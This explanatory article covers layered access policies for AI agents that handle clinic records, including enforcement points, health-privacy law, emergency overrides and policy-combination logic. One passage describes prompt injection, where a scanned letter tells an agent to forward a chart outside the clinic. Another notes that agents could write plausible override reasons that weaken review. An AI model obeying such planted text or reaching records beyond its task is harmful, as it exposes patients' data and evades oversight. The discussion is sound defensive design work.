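# Layered policies controlling what AI agents may do with sensitive data

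## What layered data rules are and how an AI agent reaches records

A layered policy is a set of rules at several levels that together determine who may do what with a piece of data. An organisation writes general rules for everyone, then narrower ones for particular records, users or situations. Hospitals, banks and personnel departments have long governed their staff this way. They now need the same rules to govern AI agents, which are language models that take several steps towards a goal and act through tools such as database queries or email. A doctor who used to open a chart and type a referral letter can have an agent do both, so the agent needs access to the chart. The organisation has to choose how each rule will be applied. Fixed software can decide some rules, others need human judgement, and sometimes the decision is left to the model.

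### A clinic with four layers

Imagine a small clinic with the following policy.

- Organisation layer: a clinician's agent may read the charts of that clinician's assigned patients, and no agent may send a chart outside the clinic.
- Record layer: the mental-health notes of one patient, Amina, are open only to her psychiatrist, Dr Berg.
- User layer: the billing clerk's agent sees billing codes only.
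- Situation layer: in a declared emergency any doctor on duty may read any chart, and someone reviews the access afterwards.

Several of these rules are based on legal duties, and the rules can conflict. For example, Amina is assigned to Dr Lind, a general practitioner. The organisation layer gives Dr Lind's agent access to Amina's chart, the record layer blocks part of it, and a declared emergency might restore access to that part. The clinic therefore also needs a combination rule to decide the outcome when several layers apply to one request.

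### The path of one request

Suppose Dr Lind types, "Summarise Amina's care over the past year and email it to her cardiologist at the city hospital." The clinic's application, an ordinary program built around the model, sends the model her words along with a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the agent) and a list of available tools. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the tool definitions also go into the system message, so the model receives the request, the instructions and the tool list as one body of text.

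The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a chart search for patient Amina over the last twelve months. The call itself does not access the database. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application extracts the arguments, runs the query and adds the output to the conversation. The model then either makes another tool call, which the application handles the same way, or writes its final answer. Dr Lind's request might take a chart search, a second search for test results and a call to the email tool.

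Anthropic runs the code for web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the whole loop can finish before the customer's application receives anything. A clinic that enables such a tool can't insert its own check between the call and the result.

Whatever the tools return stays in the model's context, the text from which it composes the reply. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a test of workplace agents, formally defines *E* as the union of all the sets of entries that the agent's queries return during a task. The task divides *E* into essential entries, which the reply needs, and sensitive entries, which this recipient should not get. A leak occurs when the final reply discloses any sensitive entry. For the cardiologist, Amina's heart medication is essential and her mental-health notes are sensitive, but a broad search for "Amina, past year" could return both. The clinic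 can keep the notes out of *E* or try to keep them out of the reply. Keeping them out of *E* is easier for software, because a record in a database still has a name and an owner, while a paraphrase in an email may have neither.

The same task involves several steps, and each needs its own permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, identifies four of them: reading a resource, delegating part of the work to another agent, passing data to a hosted service, and releasing the result outside the organisation. Dr Lind's permission to read the chart does not include permission to send it. If her agent uses an outside service to draft the summary, the chart text leaves the clinic before anyone sends an email.

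### Where a rule can act

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists six places along this path where software can stop a call. The clinic examples in the table are illustrations.

| Place of the check | What the check has to go on | What can escape it | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | Calls that take another route to the tool | Reject an email call from the billing clerk's agent |
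| In the program that runs the loop | The task, earlier steps, any helper agents | Anything outside that one framework | Block an email that follows a chart search |
| In a wrapper around one tool | That tool's arguments | Side effects hidden inside the tool | Refuse addresses outside the clinic |
| In a gateway before the tool server | The record, the operation, the credential | The purpose of the task | Compare Amina's name with Dr Lind's patient list |
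| In the operating system | Files, processes, network connections | Whether a permitted action suits the task | Cut off unknown network hosts |
| In the record system itself | The record and the operation | Everyone in the chain except the credential holder | Return only billing codes to the clerk's account |

A check close to the data has more power to stop a call than one close to the model, but it has less information about the task and may have no information beyond whose credential was used. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend stacking several checks.

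The order of steps inside a search also matters, because ranking the full results before filtering them could reveal something through the ranking alone. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate between an assistant and a document store. The system first turns the query into a list of identifiers for candidate documents. The gate then decides which candidates to permit, and the system fetches only those documents and adds them to the model's context. The gate's decision doesn't depend on the wording of the request, so no phrasing can widen the requester's access.

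A simpler safeguard, which OpenAI recommends, is to have the application supply the arguments it already has instead of asking the model for them. In the clinic, the application can insert Dr Lind's identity into every chart query, so the model has no field in which to enter another doctor's name.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in software

The clinic could put "never send a chart outside the clinic" in the system prompt. The model would take that text into account and probably comply. The clinic could also program the email tool to reject outside addresses, which would take effect whatever the model writes.

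In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls writing rules into a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her framework places each policy on two scales, one from strict to fuzzy definition and one from hard to soft enforcement. Hard mechanisms are deterministic, while soft ones rely on a model and carry no guarantee. Anyone can attempt to enforce any rule through a prompt, and Baracaldo suspects that this ease explains the method's popularity. Surapani and colleagues reach a similar position from a computer security perspective. They grant that training can make a model propose fewer improper calls, but say its compliance remains probabilistic and leaves no record of a policy decision. They would treat the model's output as a request to be judged.

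Instructions in prompts are still useful. They help an agent plan sensibly, and some rules have no stricter form of enforcement. Baracaldo's example is a ban on sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement), for which nobody has a deterministic test. Such a test can cover only part of the clinic's ban on sending charts. Software can check whether an address is outside the clinic, but a fixed rule is a crude way to decide whether three sentences about Amina's year amount to "a chart".

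A policy engine usually enforces the strict rules. It is software outside the model that applies written rules to a request and returns a decision. When Dr Lind's agent asks for Amina's mental-health notes, the engine looks up the rule for those notes and returns "deny". In the standard design that Baracaldo describes, an enforcement point intercepts the request and passes it to a decision point, which consults a separate store of policies. Because the policies are stored separately, the clinic can change a rule without rewriting the application. The decision may also include an obligation, a duty attached to the permission. For example, the engine could answer an emergency doctor's request with "permit, and log for review", and the enforcement point would have to do the logging. This kind of deliberate, reviewed exception is an emergency override, often called "break the glass".

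Some agent software already has layers of this sort. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a program for running agents, defines its permission decision as a function

*D*: *T* × *A* × *Σ* × *P* → {allow, prompt, deny}

where *T* stands for the tools, *A* for the possible arguments, *Σ* for the current state of the run and *P* for the policy. "Prompt" here means a pause for confirmation. The policy draws on hard safety checks, restrictions for a single run, rules from the user or host program, presets for the chosen mode, and defaults for each tool. The layering is deliberate. Some operations should fail before the ordinary rules come into play, and a broad permission should not hide a restriction that belongs to one task.

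Software that implements a rule may not enforce all of it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. Because the credential omits the limits on content and recipient, the mail service would accept it and deliver any message to anyone, even though every component works as designed.

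### Lists, roles, attributes and labels

Rules must be written in terms that an engine can test. The standard vocabulary is in the *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

An access list specifies which people or roles may receive a record. The list for Amina's mental-health notes has one entry, Dr Berg. Lists are simple to understand but easy to neglect, and Hu and colleagues note that people accumulate privileges when nobody removes their names.

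Role-based access control assigns permissions to job roles, and people get those permissions by holding the role. For example, a clinic's billing clerk may read billing codes, and whoever next takes the job gets the same permission.

Attribute-based access control grants or denies a request based on properties of the requester, the record, the action and the circumstances. The clinic's engine would let an on-duty doctor read a chart if the patient is on her list or she is working in a declared emergency. Hu and colleagues treat the other two methods as special cases in which identity or role is the only attribute. Compound conditions are hard to express with roles alone. The clinic would need one role for doctors on duty, another for doctors on duty during an emergency, and so on, a problem known as "role explosion".

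A sensitivity label is a tag on a record that says how sensitive its content is. Amina's notes might be labelled "clinical, sensitive" and the clinic's opening hours "public". In Thornton and colleagues' design, the label also determines what a requester needs in order to open the record. Public and internal documents require only a permitted role. Clinical, financial and employment records also require an assignment, which is a registered link between the requester and the person the record concerns, because a role alone would let any doctor open any patient's chart.

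Even this scheme would not fully express the example clinic's policy. The scheme's access lists contain only roles, and its assignments link a requester to a patient rather than to part of the patient's file. Dr Lind and Dr Berg are both doctors assigned to Amina, so the gate would give both access to her mental-health notes. Labels also apply to whole documents, so if one document holds a diagnosis and a billing code, the billing clerk's agent gets both or neither. The clinic would have to name individuals in its access lists and split its records into smaller pieces.

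### Contextual integrity

These methods say how to test a request. They leave open what makes a disclosure right or wrong, and much of the research on agents takes its answer from contextual integrity, a theory that Nissenbaum (2004) set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. On this view privacy means that information flows by the norms of its context, which is a different thing from secrecy. The textbook section *6.6.3 Privacy* in Bit by Bit illustrates the idea with a doctor who shares health records with another doctor, which few patients mind, and one who sells them to a marketing company. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum describes a flow by five parameters:

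- The data subject is the person the information is about. Amina is the subject of her chart.
- The sender passes the information on. Dr Lind is the sender of the email, though her agent writes it.
- The recipient gets it. Here that is the cardiologist at the city hospital.
- The information type is the kind of content. A list of heart medicines is one type and a psychotherapy note another.
- The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves. Dr Lind sends the summary in confidence, for Amina's treatment.

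Changing any one of them can make a proper flow improper. Sending the same summary to Amina's employer, for example, would breach the clinic's norms.

Most of the five translate easily into fields that software can read. In Thornton and colleagues' labels, the access list constrains the recipient and the sensitivity tier helps describe the information type. The transmission principle is harder to translate, and their gate uses role and assignment as a proxy for it instead of testing it separately. The gate would therefore give the same answer to a doctor who opens an assigned patient's chart to treat her and one who opens it out of curiosity.

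The theory also needs a norm to start from. Thornton and colleagues point out that HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, may limit who can read a clinical record without specifying which nurse in a clinic should read a particular patient's record. They assign that decision to an accountable person or body, and the software applies it.

### Why agents strain rules made for people

Access rules for staff rely on unwritten habits. A doctor reads charts one at a time, mostly those of patients she is treating, and would hesitate over a strange request. Her permissions can be broader than her work requires because she will not use most of them on a given day. An AI agent with the same permissions may not have these habits.

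The user states a goal and the agent chooses the queries. Dr Lind asked for a summary without saying how to gather the material. One plan is to retrieve the cardiology entries and summarise them inside the clinic, and another is to pull the entire chart and send it to a hosted service. Zhou and Zhang write *A*(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires and *G* for those the user has granted. The agent should look for plans that do the job well enough and satisfy *A*(π) ⊆ *G*, then compare how much access and disclosure each involves. A system that fixes the plan first can grant only the permissions that plan needs and still grant too much, if a less intrusive plan was available.

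Agents also often inherit all of their user's permissions. Thornton and colleagues make this a principle, which ensures that the assistant can never reach more than its user could. But it doesn't limit the agent to what the task requires. Dr Lind's login opens the charts of all her patients, even when a question about Amina requires only Amina's chart. Ordinary permissions are too coarse to prevent this because, as Surapani and colleagues observe, a scope such as "read files" doesn't specify the purpose, the relevant documents or when the task ends.

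An agent that borrows a person's authority can also become what computer scientists call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate powers that someone else tricks into using them. For example, a letter scanned into Amina's chart might contain a line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. If the agent followed that instruction, it would be using Dr Lind's valid credentials, so the mail system would not flag the email. Planting instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection.

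An agent can also combine records faster than a person can. The rules may allow it to read a sensitive file and to send an email, even though the clinic wants to prevent it from doing one after the other. Pieces of data that are harmless separately can also reveal sensitive information when combined. The billing clerk's agent sees only billing codes, but a code for weekly psychotherapy reveals a good deal about what Dr Berg's notes contain. A human clerk could draw the same inference about one patient, but an agent could draw it about every patient in the clinic in a single run without breaking the user-layer rule. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such aggregation among the main unsolved problems in the field.

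Finally, an agent's work can continue after the permission it relied on has ended. If the clinic moves Amina to another doctor at noon, its engine can refuse Dr Lind's next query, but the model's context still contains the chart that Dr Lind's agent read at eleven.

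## What privacy law requires and how hospital staff have used exceptions

Privacy law in the United States and the European Union is itself layered. General rules cover most personal data, stricter rules cover certain patients or kinds of data, and exceptions allow some of what the stricter rules prohibit. A clinic's own policies must comply with these laws. Software can check some legal conditions, such as a date or a signature, but others depend on words like "necessary" and "reasonable", which someone has to interpret.

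### Minimum necessary and the exception for treatment

HIPAA generally requires organisations to use or disclose no more health data than a purpose needs, a rule called the minimum necessary standard. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, organisations must meet this standard by identifying which people or classes of staff need health data for their work, which categories of data they need, and under what conditions. This is close to a specification for role-based access control with a few attributes added.

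According to *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, organisations don't have to review each internal use of a chart, and routine disclosures can follow a standard protocol. For any other disclosure, the organisation needs criteria for limiting the data, and someone must review the request against those criteria. A clinic can write a protocol for insurance claims, but an AI agent that plans its own steps might assemble a different set of data each time, and it is unclear when the resulting disclosure stops being routine.

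The minimum necessary standard does not apply when an organisation discloses data to a health care provider for treatment, or when a provider requests data for that purpose. Dr Lind's email to Amina's cardiologist falls under this exception. If her agent attached the whole chart, it would break the clinic's own rule but not the standard. The exception does not cover the agent's earlier reading of the chart inside the clinic, because that is an internal use. The clinic's written access policy governs it. HHS accepts a policy that opens entire records to everyone involved in treatment, as long as the policy states this explicitly and justifies it. HIPAA's general rule may therefore constrain a treating doctor's agent only lightly, and a clinic that wants the agent to read only the cardiology entries has to write that rule itself.

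### Restrictions requested by a patient

Amina could have started the record layer herself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rights to request privacy protection for protected health information*, a patient may ask an organisation to restrict how it uses or discloses her data for treatment, payment or its own operations. The organisation can usually refuse, but it must agree to withhold data from a health plan if the patient, or someone else on her behalf, has paid for the service in full, the disclosure is for payment or operations, and no other law requires it. A billing agent that puts every code on file into a claim would violate such a restriction.

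Once the clinic agrees to a restriction, the restriction is binding except in emergencies. If Amina needs emergency treatment and the restricted data is needed to provide it, the clinic may use the data or disclose it to a provider treating her. If the clinic discloses the data, it must ask the provider not to use or disclose it further. This requirement is an obligation in the sense introduced earlier.

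The example clinic's situation layer is broader than this, because it would let a doctor treating one injured patient open another patient's restricted notes. Software could narrow the rule by opening only the charts of patients registered as emergency cases. A clinician would still have to judge whether treating a particular injury requires reading a psychiatric note.

The clinic can end most restrictions by informing the patient, but only for data it creates or receives afterwards. Amina's chart could then contain restricted notes from March and unrestricted ones from May, so a policy engine would have to compare the date of each note with the date of the notice.

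A separate HIPAA provision, *Technical safeguards* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires every organisation subject to the law to have a procedure for getting into its electronic records in an emergency and to give each user a unique identifier. HHS had first proposed to require access controls based on role, user or context, according to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations*, a law firm's copy of the official commentary. The final rule dropped that requirement and kept the emergency procedure, so organisations choose their own method of controlling ordinary access.

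### Stricter rules for addiction treatment

Records from federally assisted programmes that treat substance use disorders are also covered by 42 CFR Part 2, *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records*. It prohibits disclosure unless the patient consents, there is a medical emergency, or another listed circumstance applies. Even then, it does not require anyone to disclose the record.

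If Part 2 and state law disagree about whether a disclosure is allowed, Part 2 specifies that the prohibition applies, even when the state requires the disclosure. This combination rule, under which any applicable prohibition defeats every permission, is called deny-overrides. It would give the wrong answer for Amina's restriction, where the emergency exception defeats a prohibition, so an engine that applied one combination rule throughout would get one of these cases wrong.

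Part 2's emergency exception lets a programme disclose identifying data to medical personnel, to the extent necessary, in a genuine emergency when it cannot obtain the patient's prior written consent. The exception would not normally cover a patient who is awake and able to sign. A second exception covers programmes that have closed during a declared disaster. Immediately after the disclosure, the programme must record in the patient's file who received the data and where they work, who disclosed it, the date and time, and the nature of the emergency. Software can fill in most of those fields, but a person has to establish that the emergency was genuine.

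Even a refusal can breach Part 2. A programme that turns down a request must not reveal that the person has ever been treated for addiction. It may provide a copy of the regulations and say that they restrict addiction treatment records in general, but not that they restrict this patient's records. An agent that answered "I can't share Amina's addiction records" would disclose that she has such records. A fixed reply, identical whether or not the records exist, is safer than one the model composes.

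HHS's 2024 changes brought Part 2 closer to HIPAA. According to an HHS fact sheet, a patient can now sign a single consent for all future treatment, payment and operations. Health care providers and other organisations under HIPAA that receive records with this consent may pass them on under HIPAA's rules and do not have to keep them separate from other records. Nobody may use the records in legal proceedings against the patient without her specific consent or a court order. Organisations had to comply by 16 February 2026, and The HIPAA Journal reports that HHS announced an enforcement programme three days earlier.

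This combination is awkward for software because the ban on use in court still applies once the record is in the recipient's files, where the record may sit unmarked among ordinary notes. A hospital that wants an engine to enforce the ban has to label the records, although the regulation does not require it to keep them separate from other records.

### Purpose and special categories in the GDPR

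The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all kinds of personal data, including the personnel, financial and customer records that HIPAA mostly does not cover. Its purpose limitation principle requires organisations to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to process it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, an organisation considers factors such as the link between the old and new purposes, its relationship with the person concerned and the possible consequences. A policy engine can compare two purpose labels, but it cannot judge compatibility unless someone has already weighed these factors and recorded the result.

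The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. It has no blanket exemption for treatment, so a European clinic could not justify attaching Amina's entire chart merely by showing that the recipient was her cardiologist.

A stricter layer covers special-category data, which includes data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used for identification. The GDPR prohibits processing such data unless a listed condition applies. One condition is explicit consent. Another allows processing to protect the vital interests of someone who is unable to consent, which resembles the emergency exception in Part 2. The condition for health care requires a professional bound by secrecy to do the processing or take responsibility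 for it. If Dr Lind's agent reads the chart, Dr Lind or another such professional must therefore be responsible for that reading. Member states can add a further layer of conditions for health data.

### Turning legal text into rules a machine can read

Patient consent is among the easier parts to encode. A Part 2 consent must identify the patient, the people or class of people who may disclose the data, the recipients, the information and the purpose. It must also be signed and dated, and state an expiry date or event. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, has a "Consent" format with fields for many of these items, and the format can nest exceptions inside a general permission or refusal. A policy engine can reject an expired consent. Part 2 also invalidates a consent that the record holder could have found to be false through reasonable diligence, which an engine cannot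 determine from the form's fields.

Dabral, Tosch and Martens (2022), in *Exploring Consequences of Privacy Policies with Narrative Generation via Answer Set Programming*, encoded parts of HIPAA as logical rules, building on earlier work by Lam and colleagues. Each clause has a category (the cases it covers), exceptions, requirements that must hold beforehand and obligations that someone must fulfil afterwards:

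- permits = category ∧ ¬exception ∧ requirement ∧ obligation
- forbids = category ∧ ¬exception ∧ (¬requirement ∨ ¬obligation)
- not applicable = ¬category ∨ exception

The emergency clause in Part 2 fits this pattern. Its category is a disclosure of identifying data to medical personnel, its requirement is a genuine emergency in which consent cannot be obtained, and its obligation is a written record of the disclosure. Whether the disclosure is lawful therefore depends on a record that does not yet exist when the engine must grant or deny access. The engine can at best grant access and then check that the record is written.

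Dabral and colleagues used their rules to generate possible sequences of events. They asked when an employer could obtain the health data of an employee named Bob, and the program showed that his doctor could not disclose it if Bob had quit before the employer requested the data. An engine would therefore need current employment data to apply the clause. Encoding the law also took expert judgement, because legal texts omit events that a program needs. For example, a hospital can disclose only data it has acquired, so someone had to add a visit to the doctor as an event.

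### Owners, training, logs and sanctions

HIPAA's *Administrative requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also require an organisation to appoint a privacy official responsible for its policies, train its staff, and retrain them when a material change in policy affects their work. The organisation must give people a way to complain, apply sanctions to staff who break the rules, limit the damage from any breach it knows of, and keep the paperwork for six years. The Code's *Security and Privacy* also requires it to appoint a security official and regularly review audit logs and access reports.

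These duties make up for weaknesses in the written rules. The privacy official can settle cases the policy does not cover, and training can teach staff what "necessary" means on their ward. A log lets the organisation catch a wrongful access that no rule blocked, and a complaint can reveal one that nobody noticed in the log. With these checks, a hospital can give staff fairly broad permissions without accepting every use of them.

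### How hospital staff have used overrides

An emergency override depends on this apparatus more than any other rule does. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes a medical data card whose override requires the clinician to give a reason and automatically logs the access for review. Norwegian hospitals have long had a similar mechanism, sometimes called self-authorisation, and their logs show how staff used it in daily work.

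In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined access logs from a hospital record system that allowed exceptions to its role-based rules. So many staff used the exceptions, and so often, that Røstad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons staff entered were too uninformative to help.

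*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review of ways to analyse staff behaviour, cites figures from a study of access control in Norway. It reports that 12,298 staff, about 45% of the system's users, had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records through self-authorisation. These second-hand figures count people and records rather than accesses. A staff member or record is counted after a single override, so the share of all accesses that bypassed the normal rules could be much lower. Still, self-authorisation was part of ordinary work, since nearly half of users had done it.

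Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that clinicians need some way around strict access rules because care is often unpredictable and hard to map onto them. It recommends rules that follow the process of care. On this account, many overrides were probably legitimate accesses that the role-based rules had failed to anticipate, so frequent overrides do not show that staff were snooping. The logs could not show how many were improper, because there were too many overrides, with reasons too vague, for an audit to be feasible.

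If staff routinely use exceptions, the written rule describes practice poorly and later review is the real safeguard. *Fact sheet 14*, a Norwegian guidance document, requires a documented reason whenever staff grant themselves access, and requires the organisation to follow up each incident as a departure from normal procedure. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a student thesis, simulated the workload for a fictional large hospital with role-based rules. In the simulation, a complete audit of the override log was not feasible, and checking even a few percent of the entries was a very large job.

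For example, if a hypothetical hospital logged 100,000 overrides a month and each took five minutes to review, auditing them all would take more than 8,300 hours, or about fifty people working full time. A 3% sample would still take 250 hours and would miss most isolated cases of misuse.

The simulation also covered decision-based access control, in which staff gain access through recorded decisions about a patient's care. For example, a decision to refer Amina to a cardiologist could give him access to the relevant part of her chart. According to the thesis, this should reduce the audit burden and save staff time unblocking records. The hospital was fictional, so the result is weaker evidence than Røstad and Edsberg's logs. Both still suggest making the ordinary rule fit the work so that overrides become rare enough to investigate.

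The Norwegian findings are a limited guide to other organisations. They come from hospitals in one country, Røstad and Edsberg's data is two decades old, and a bank or personnel department has fewer emergencies that could justify opening a record at once. The problem of reviewing exceptions applies more widely, because any organisation whose staff use an exception frequently will produce a log that nobody has time to read.

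### What carries over from staff to software

Identity checks and logs carry over well to AI agents. HIPAA's technical safeguards already refer to access by "persons or software programs", so a clinic can give an agent its own identifier and access rights. If the agent uses a doctor's login instead, the log may not show which of them opened a record. Software can also log each tool call with its exact arguments, which gives a more detailed record than most doctors would write.

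Access to records is harder to review for AI agents than for doctors, because an agent can open far more records in a day. Software can do part of the review by comparing each access with appointments, referrals and patient lists, and passing the unexplained ones to a person. This helps only to the extent that those records are accurate. The software may flag a doctor who opened a record to give a colleague informal advice, and miss one who opened a record out of curiosity if the patient was on her list.

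Written reasons for overrides, already of limited use, may become less useful when agents write them. Having to stop and type a reason may discourage a nurse from making an unnecessary override, and a vague answer can at least prompt a follow-up question. An agent can easily produce a fluent, specific reason for any access, so reviewers would have more to read and less reason to be suspicious. The clinic could leave the override out of the agent's tools, so that only a doctor can use it and the reason in the log comes from her.

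Sanctions depend more than other safeguards on the user being human. The prospect of losing her job can deter a clerk from opening a neighbour's chart, even when no one is checking. The clinic can withdraw an AI agent's access after a violation, but there is little reason to expect that possibility to deter the model beforehand as the threat of dismissal deters an employee. Training may make the model more cautious, but the developer usually controls that training, while HIPAA's duty to sanction concerns the clinic's own workforce.

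The clinic can still discipline Dr Lind for what she asks an agent to do, or discipline the employee who gave the agent too many permissions. The threat of discipline can influence only the choices those people make. If Dr Lind asks for a summary and the agent searches the psychiatric notes without being asked, she may not learn of the search until someone reads the log.

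## How general and specific rules combine in theory

Before software can keep Dr Lind's agent out of the psychiatric notes, the clinic has to choose a combination rule, which determines the outcome when one policy permits an action and another forbids it. No single choice fits all the relevant law. The addiction-treatment regulations call for deny-overrides, meaning that any prohibition beats any permission, while HIPAA allows an emergency to override an agreed restriction. Computer scientists were studying the problem by the early 2000s, and recent proposals for AI agents still differ on whether a narrower rule should ever be able to lift a broader prohibition.

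### One request under four combination rules

During a declared emergency at the clinic, Dr Chen asks an agent for Amina's mental-health notes. The situation layer permits his request, with a review afterwards, because he is on duty during the emergency. The record layer prohibits it because Amina is not one of his patients. The organisation layer gives him no permission, and the user layer does not apply.

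| Combination rule | How it decides | Result for Dr Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Every applicable layer must permit the request | Refuse, because only the situation layer permits it |
| Deny-overrides | Any applicable prohibition defeats every permission | Refuse, because the record layer prohibits it |
| More specific rule wins | The narrower of two conflicting rules prevails | Unclear, because the two rules are narrow in different ways |
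| Explicit priority | Someone has ranked the named rules in advance | Permit with review, if the emergency rule ranks highest |

Intersection and deny-overrides give the same result here, but they can differ. If Dr Chen asks for Amina's allergies instead, deny-overrides allows the request, because the emergency rule permits it and nothing prohibits it. Intersection still blocks it, because the organisation layer gives him no permission. This assumes that the organisation rule merely withholds permission from other doctors. If the clinic meant "only the clinician's own patients", the rule is a prohibition and both methods block the request. Policies in ordinary English often don't specify which is meant, so whoever encodes them has to decide.

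The third method needs a definition of "more specific". A natural definition is that rule A is more specific than rule B if B covers every request that A covers, and more. This works when one rule falls entirely within another, as "Dr Lind's agent may send charts to the city hospital" falls within "no agent may send a chart outside the clinic". But the record rule covers requests for Amina's notes from anyone at any time, and the emergency rule covers requests for any chart from doctors on duty during an emergency. Both cover Dr Chen's request, but neither covers every request the other does, so the definition doesn't rank them. The clinic could instead treat the rule with more conditions as more specific, but then an author could give a rule priority by adding a condition that changes nothing, such as "at this clinic".

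Explicit priority gives a clear answer, provided that someone foresaw the conflict and ranked the two rules.

Commercial policy engines offer further options. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, a vendor's documentation, describes "permit overrides", under which any permission defeats every prohibition, and "first applicable", which applies the first matching rule. Permit overrides would give Dr Chen access. It would also let Dr Lind read the psychiatric notes on an ordinary day, because the organisation layer permits her to read Amina's chart and that permission would defeat any prohibition in the record layer. First applicable makes the outcome depend on the order of the rules.

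### Four properties of a policy language

*Enterprise Privacy Authorization Language (EPAL)* (Ashley, Hada and colleagues, 2003) specifies IBM's language for company privacy policies, which has that dependence on order built in. IBM submitted it to the web standards body W3C. An EPAL rule permits or prohibits an action by a category of user on a category of data for a stated purpose, and can include conditions and obligations. The categories form hierarchies, so a clinic can write one rule for all staff and an exception for the billing office. If the record rule comes before the emergency rule in the file, EPAL denies Dr Chen access. If the two rules are swapped, it grants him access.

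Barth, Mitchell and Rosenstein (2004), in *Conflict and Combination in Privacy Policy Languages*, named four properties that a privacy policy language should have. In plain terms they are:

- **Guaranteed consistency.** No policy in the language gives contradictory answers to one request.
- **Guaranteed safety.** Nobody gains by asking in broader terms. If the psychiatric notes carry a restriction or a duty, a request for the whole chart must not escape it.
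- **Local reasoning.** A reader can tell what a rule does without reading the rest of the policy.
- **Closure under combination.** Combining two policies gives another policy in the same language, so the same engine can enforce the result.

Barth and colleagues found that EPAL achieves only one of the four properties, almost certainly consistency. *An Algebra for Composing Enterprise Privacy Policies* (Backes, Dürmuth and Steinwandt, 2004) explains that the order of the text gives every EPAL rule a different precedence, so two rules can never tie. EPAL would therefore lack safety, local reasoning and closure.

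The same ordering means that nobody can interpret a rule without reading the rules before it. A permission on line 40, for example, has no effect on a request that line 3 already prohibits.

Safety fails less obviously, through obligations attached to permissions. In the version of the language that Backes and colleagues analyse, a prohibition spreads both up and down a hierarchy, while a permission spreads only down. A ban on reading the psychiatric notes therefore also blocks a request for the whole chart, which is safe but inconvenient for someone who needs the rest of it. An obligation attached to a permission does not spread up in this way. Suppose one rule permits a doctor to read the notes and requires the clinic to notify Amina, and a later rule permits the same doctor to read the whole chart but doesn't require notice. A request for the notes triggers the notice, but a request for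 the whole chart matches only the later rule, so the doctor gets the notes and the clinic doesn't have to notify Amina.

Backes and colleagues proved that EPAL policies are not closed under AND (both policies must permit) or OR (either may permit), meaning that the combination of two policies often cannot be written as an EPAL policy. The obstacles include obligations, default answers and policies that cover different sets of data. They also identified a subset of "well-founded" policies for which both operations work. A clinic would run into the problem if it tried to merge its own ordered list of rules with the city hospital's, since different ways of interleaving the two lists give different answers.

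Closure and local reasoning matter especially for layered policies because different people write the layers. At the clinic, a privacy official might write the organisation layer and Dr Berg might write the rule for the notes, each perhaps without knowing what the other has written. Barth and colleagues proposed an extended language that has three of the four properties.

A policy language can also make conflicts easier to find before anyone depends on the answer. In *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, Halpern and Weissman (2006) restricted ordinary logic so that a program can quickly answer questions such as whether Alice may open a file. The time needed grows as a low power of the problem's size, and in some cases almost in proportion to it. Similar methods can check whether a set of policies is consistent, so software could alert the clinic to the conflict between the record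 rule and the emergency rule months before Dr Chen's request. A person would still have to choose which rule should take precedence.

The same kind of gap can exist between a company's internal rules and its public statements. Barth and Mitchell (2005) observed that companies at the time had no technology to determine whether their detailed internal policies satisfied their published privacy promises.

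### MAPL: layers that can only narrow access

One way to avoid conflicts is to stop narrower layers from granting anything. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, take this approach in MAPL, a policy language for AI agents. A MAPL policy has three parts:

*P* = (*R*, *D*, *C*)

*R* is the set of allowed resources, *D* the set of denied resources, and *C* the constraints on how an agent may use what it can reach. Combining two policies gives

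*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂, MostRestrictive(*C*₁, *C*₂))

A resource is on the allowed list only if both policies allow it, and on the denied list if either policy denies it. The stricter constraint applies, so if the organisation caps a query at 50 records and the cardiology team caps it at 5, the cap is 5. Constraints can also require an attestation, a signed statement that an earlier step took place, such as removing names before an export. If two layers require different attestations, the agent needs both.

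Write Perm(*P*) for the operations that *P* permits, meaning those whose resource is in *R*, whose resource is not in *D*, and which satisfy *C*. The central theorem is that a longer stack of layers never permits more than a shorter one:

Perm(*P*₀ ∩ … ∩ *P*ⱼ) ⊆ Perm(*P*₀ ∩ … ∩ *P*ᵢ) whenever *i* < *j*

The proof follows from the definitions. Adding a layer can only remove items from *R*, add items to *D*, and tighten *C*. None of these changes can enlarge the set of permitted operations, and the same argument applies to each further layer. A denial in any layer is also permanent, because no later layer can remove a resource from the union of denied resources.

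MAPL therefore applies intersection and deny-overrides together, and both rules lead it to refuse Dr Chen. The refusal holds whatever the model writes, as long as the enforcement software runs correctly and nobody has tampered with the stored policies. Rajagopalan and Rao assume both conditions.

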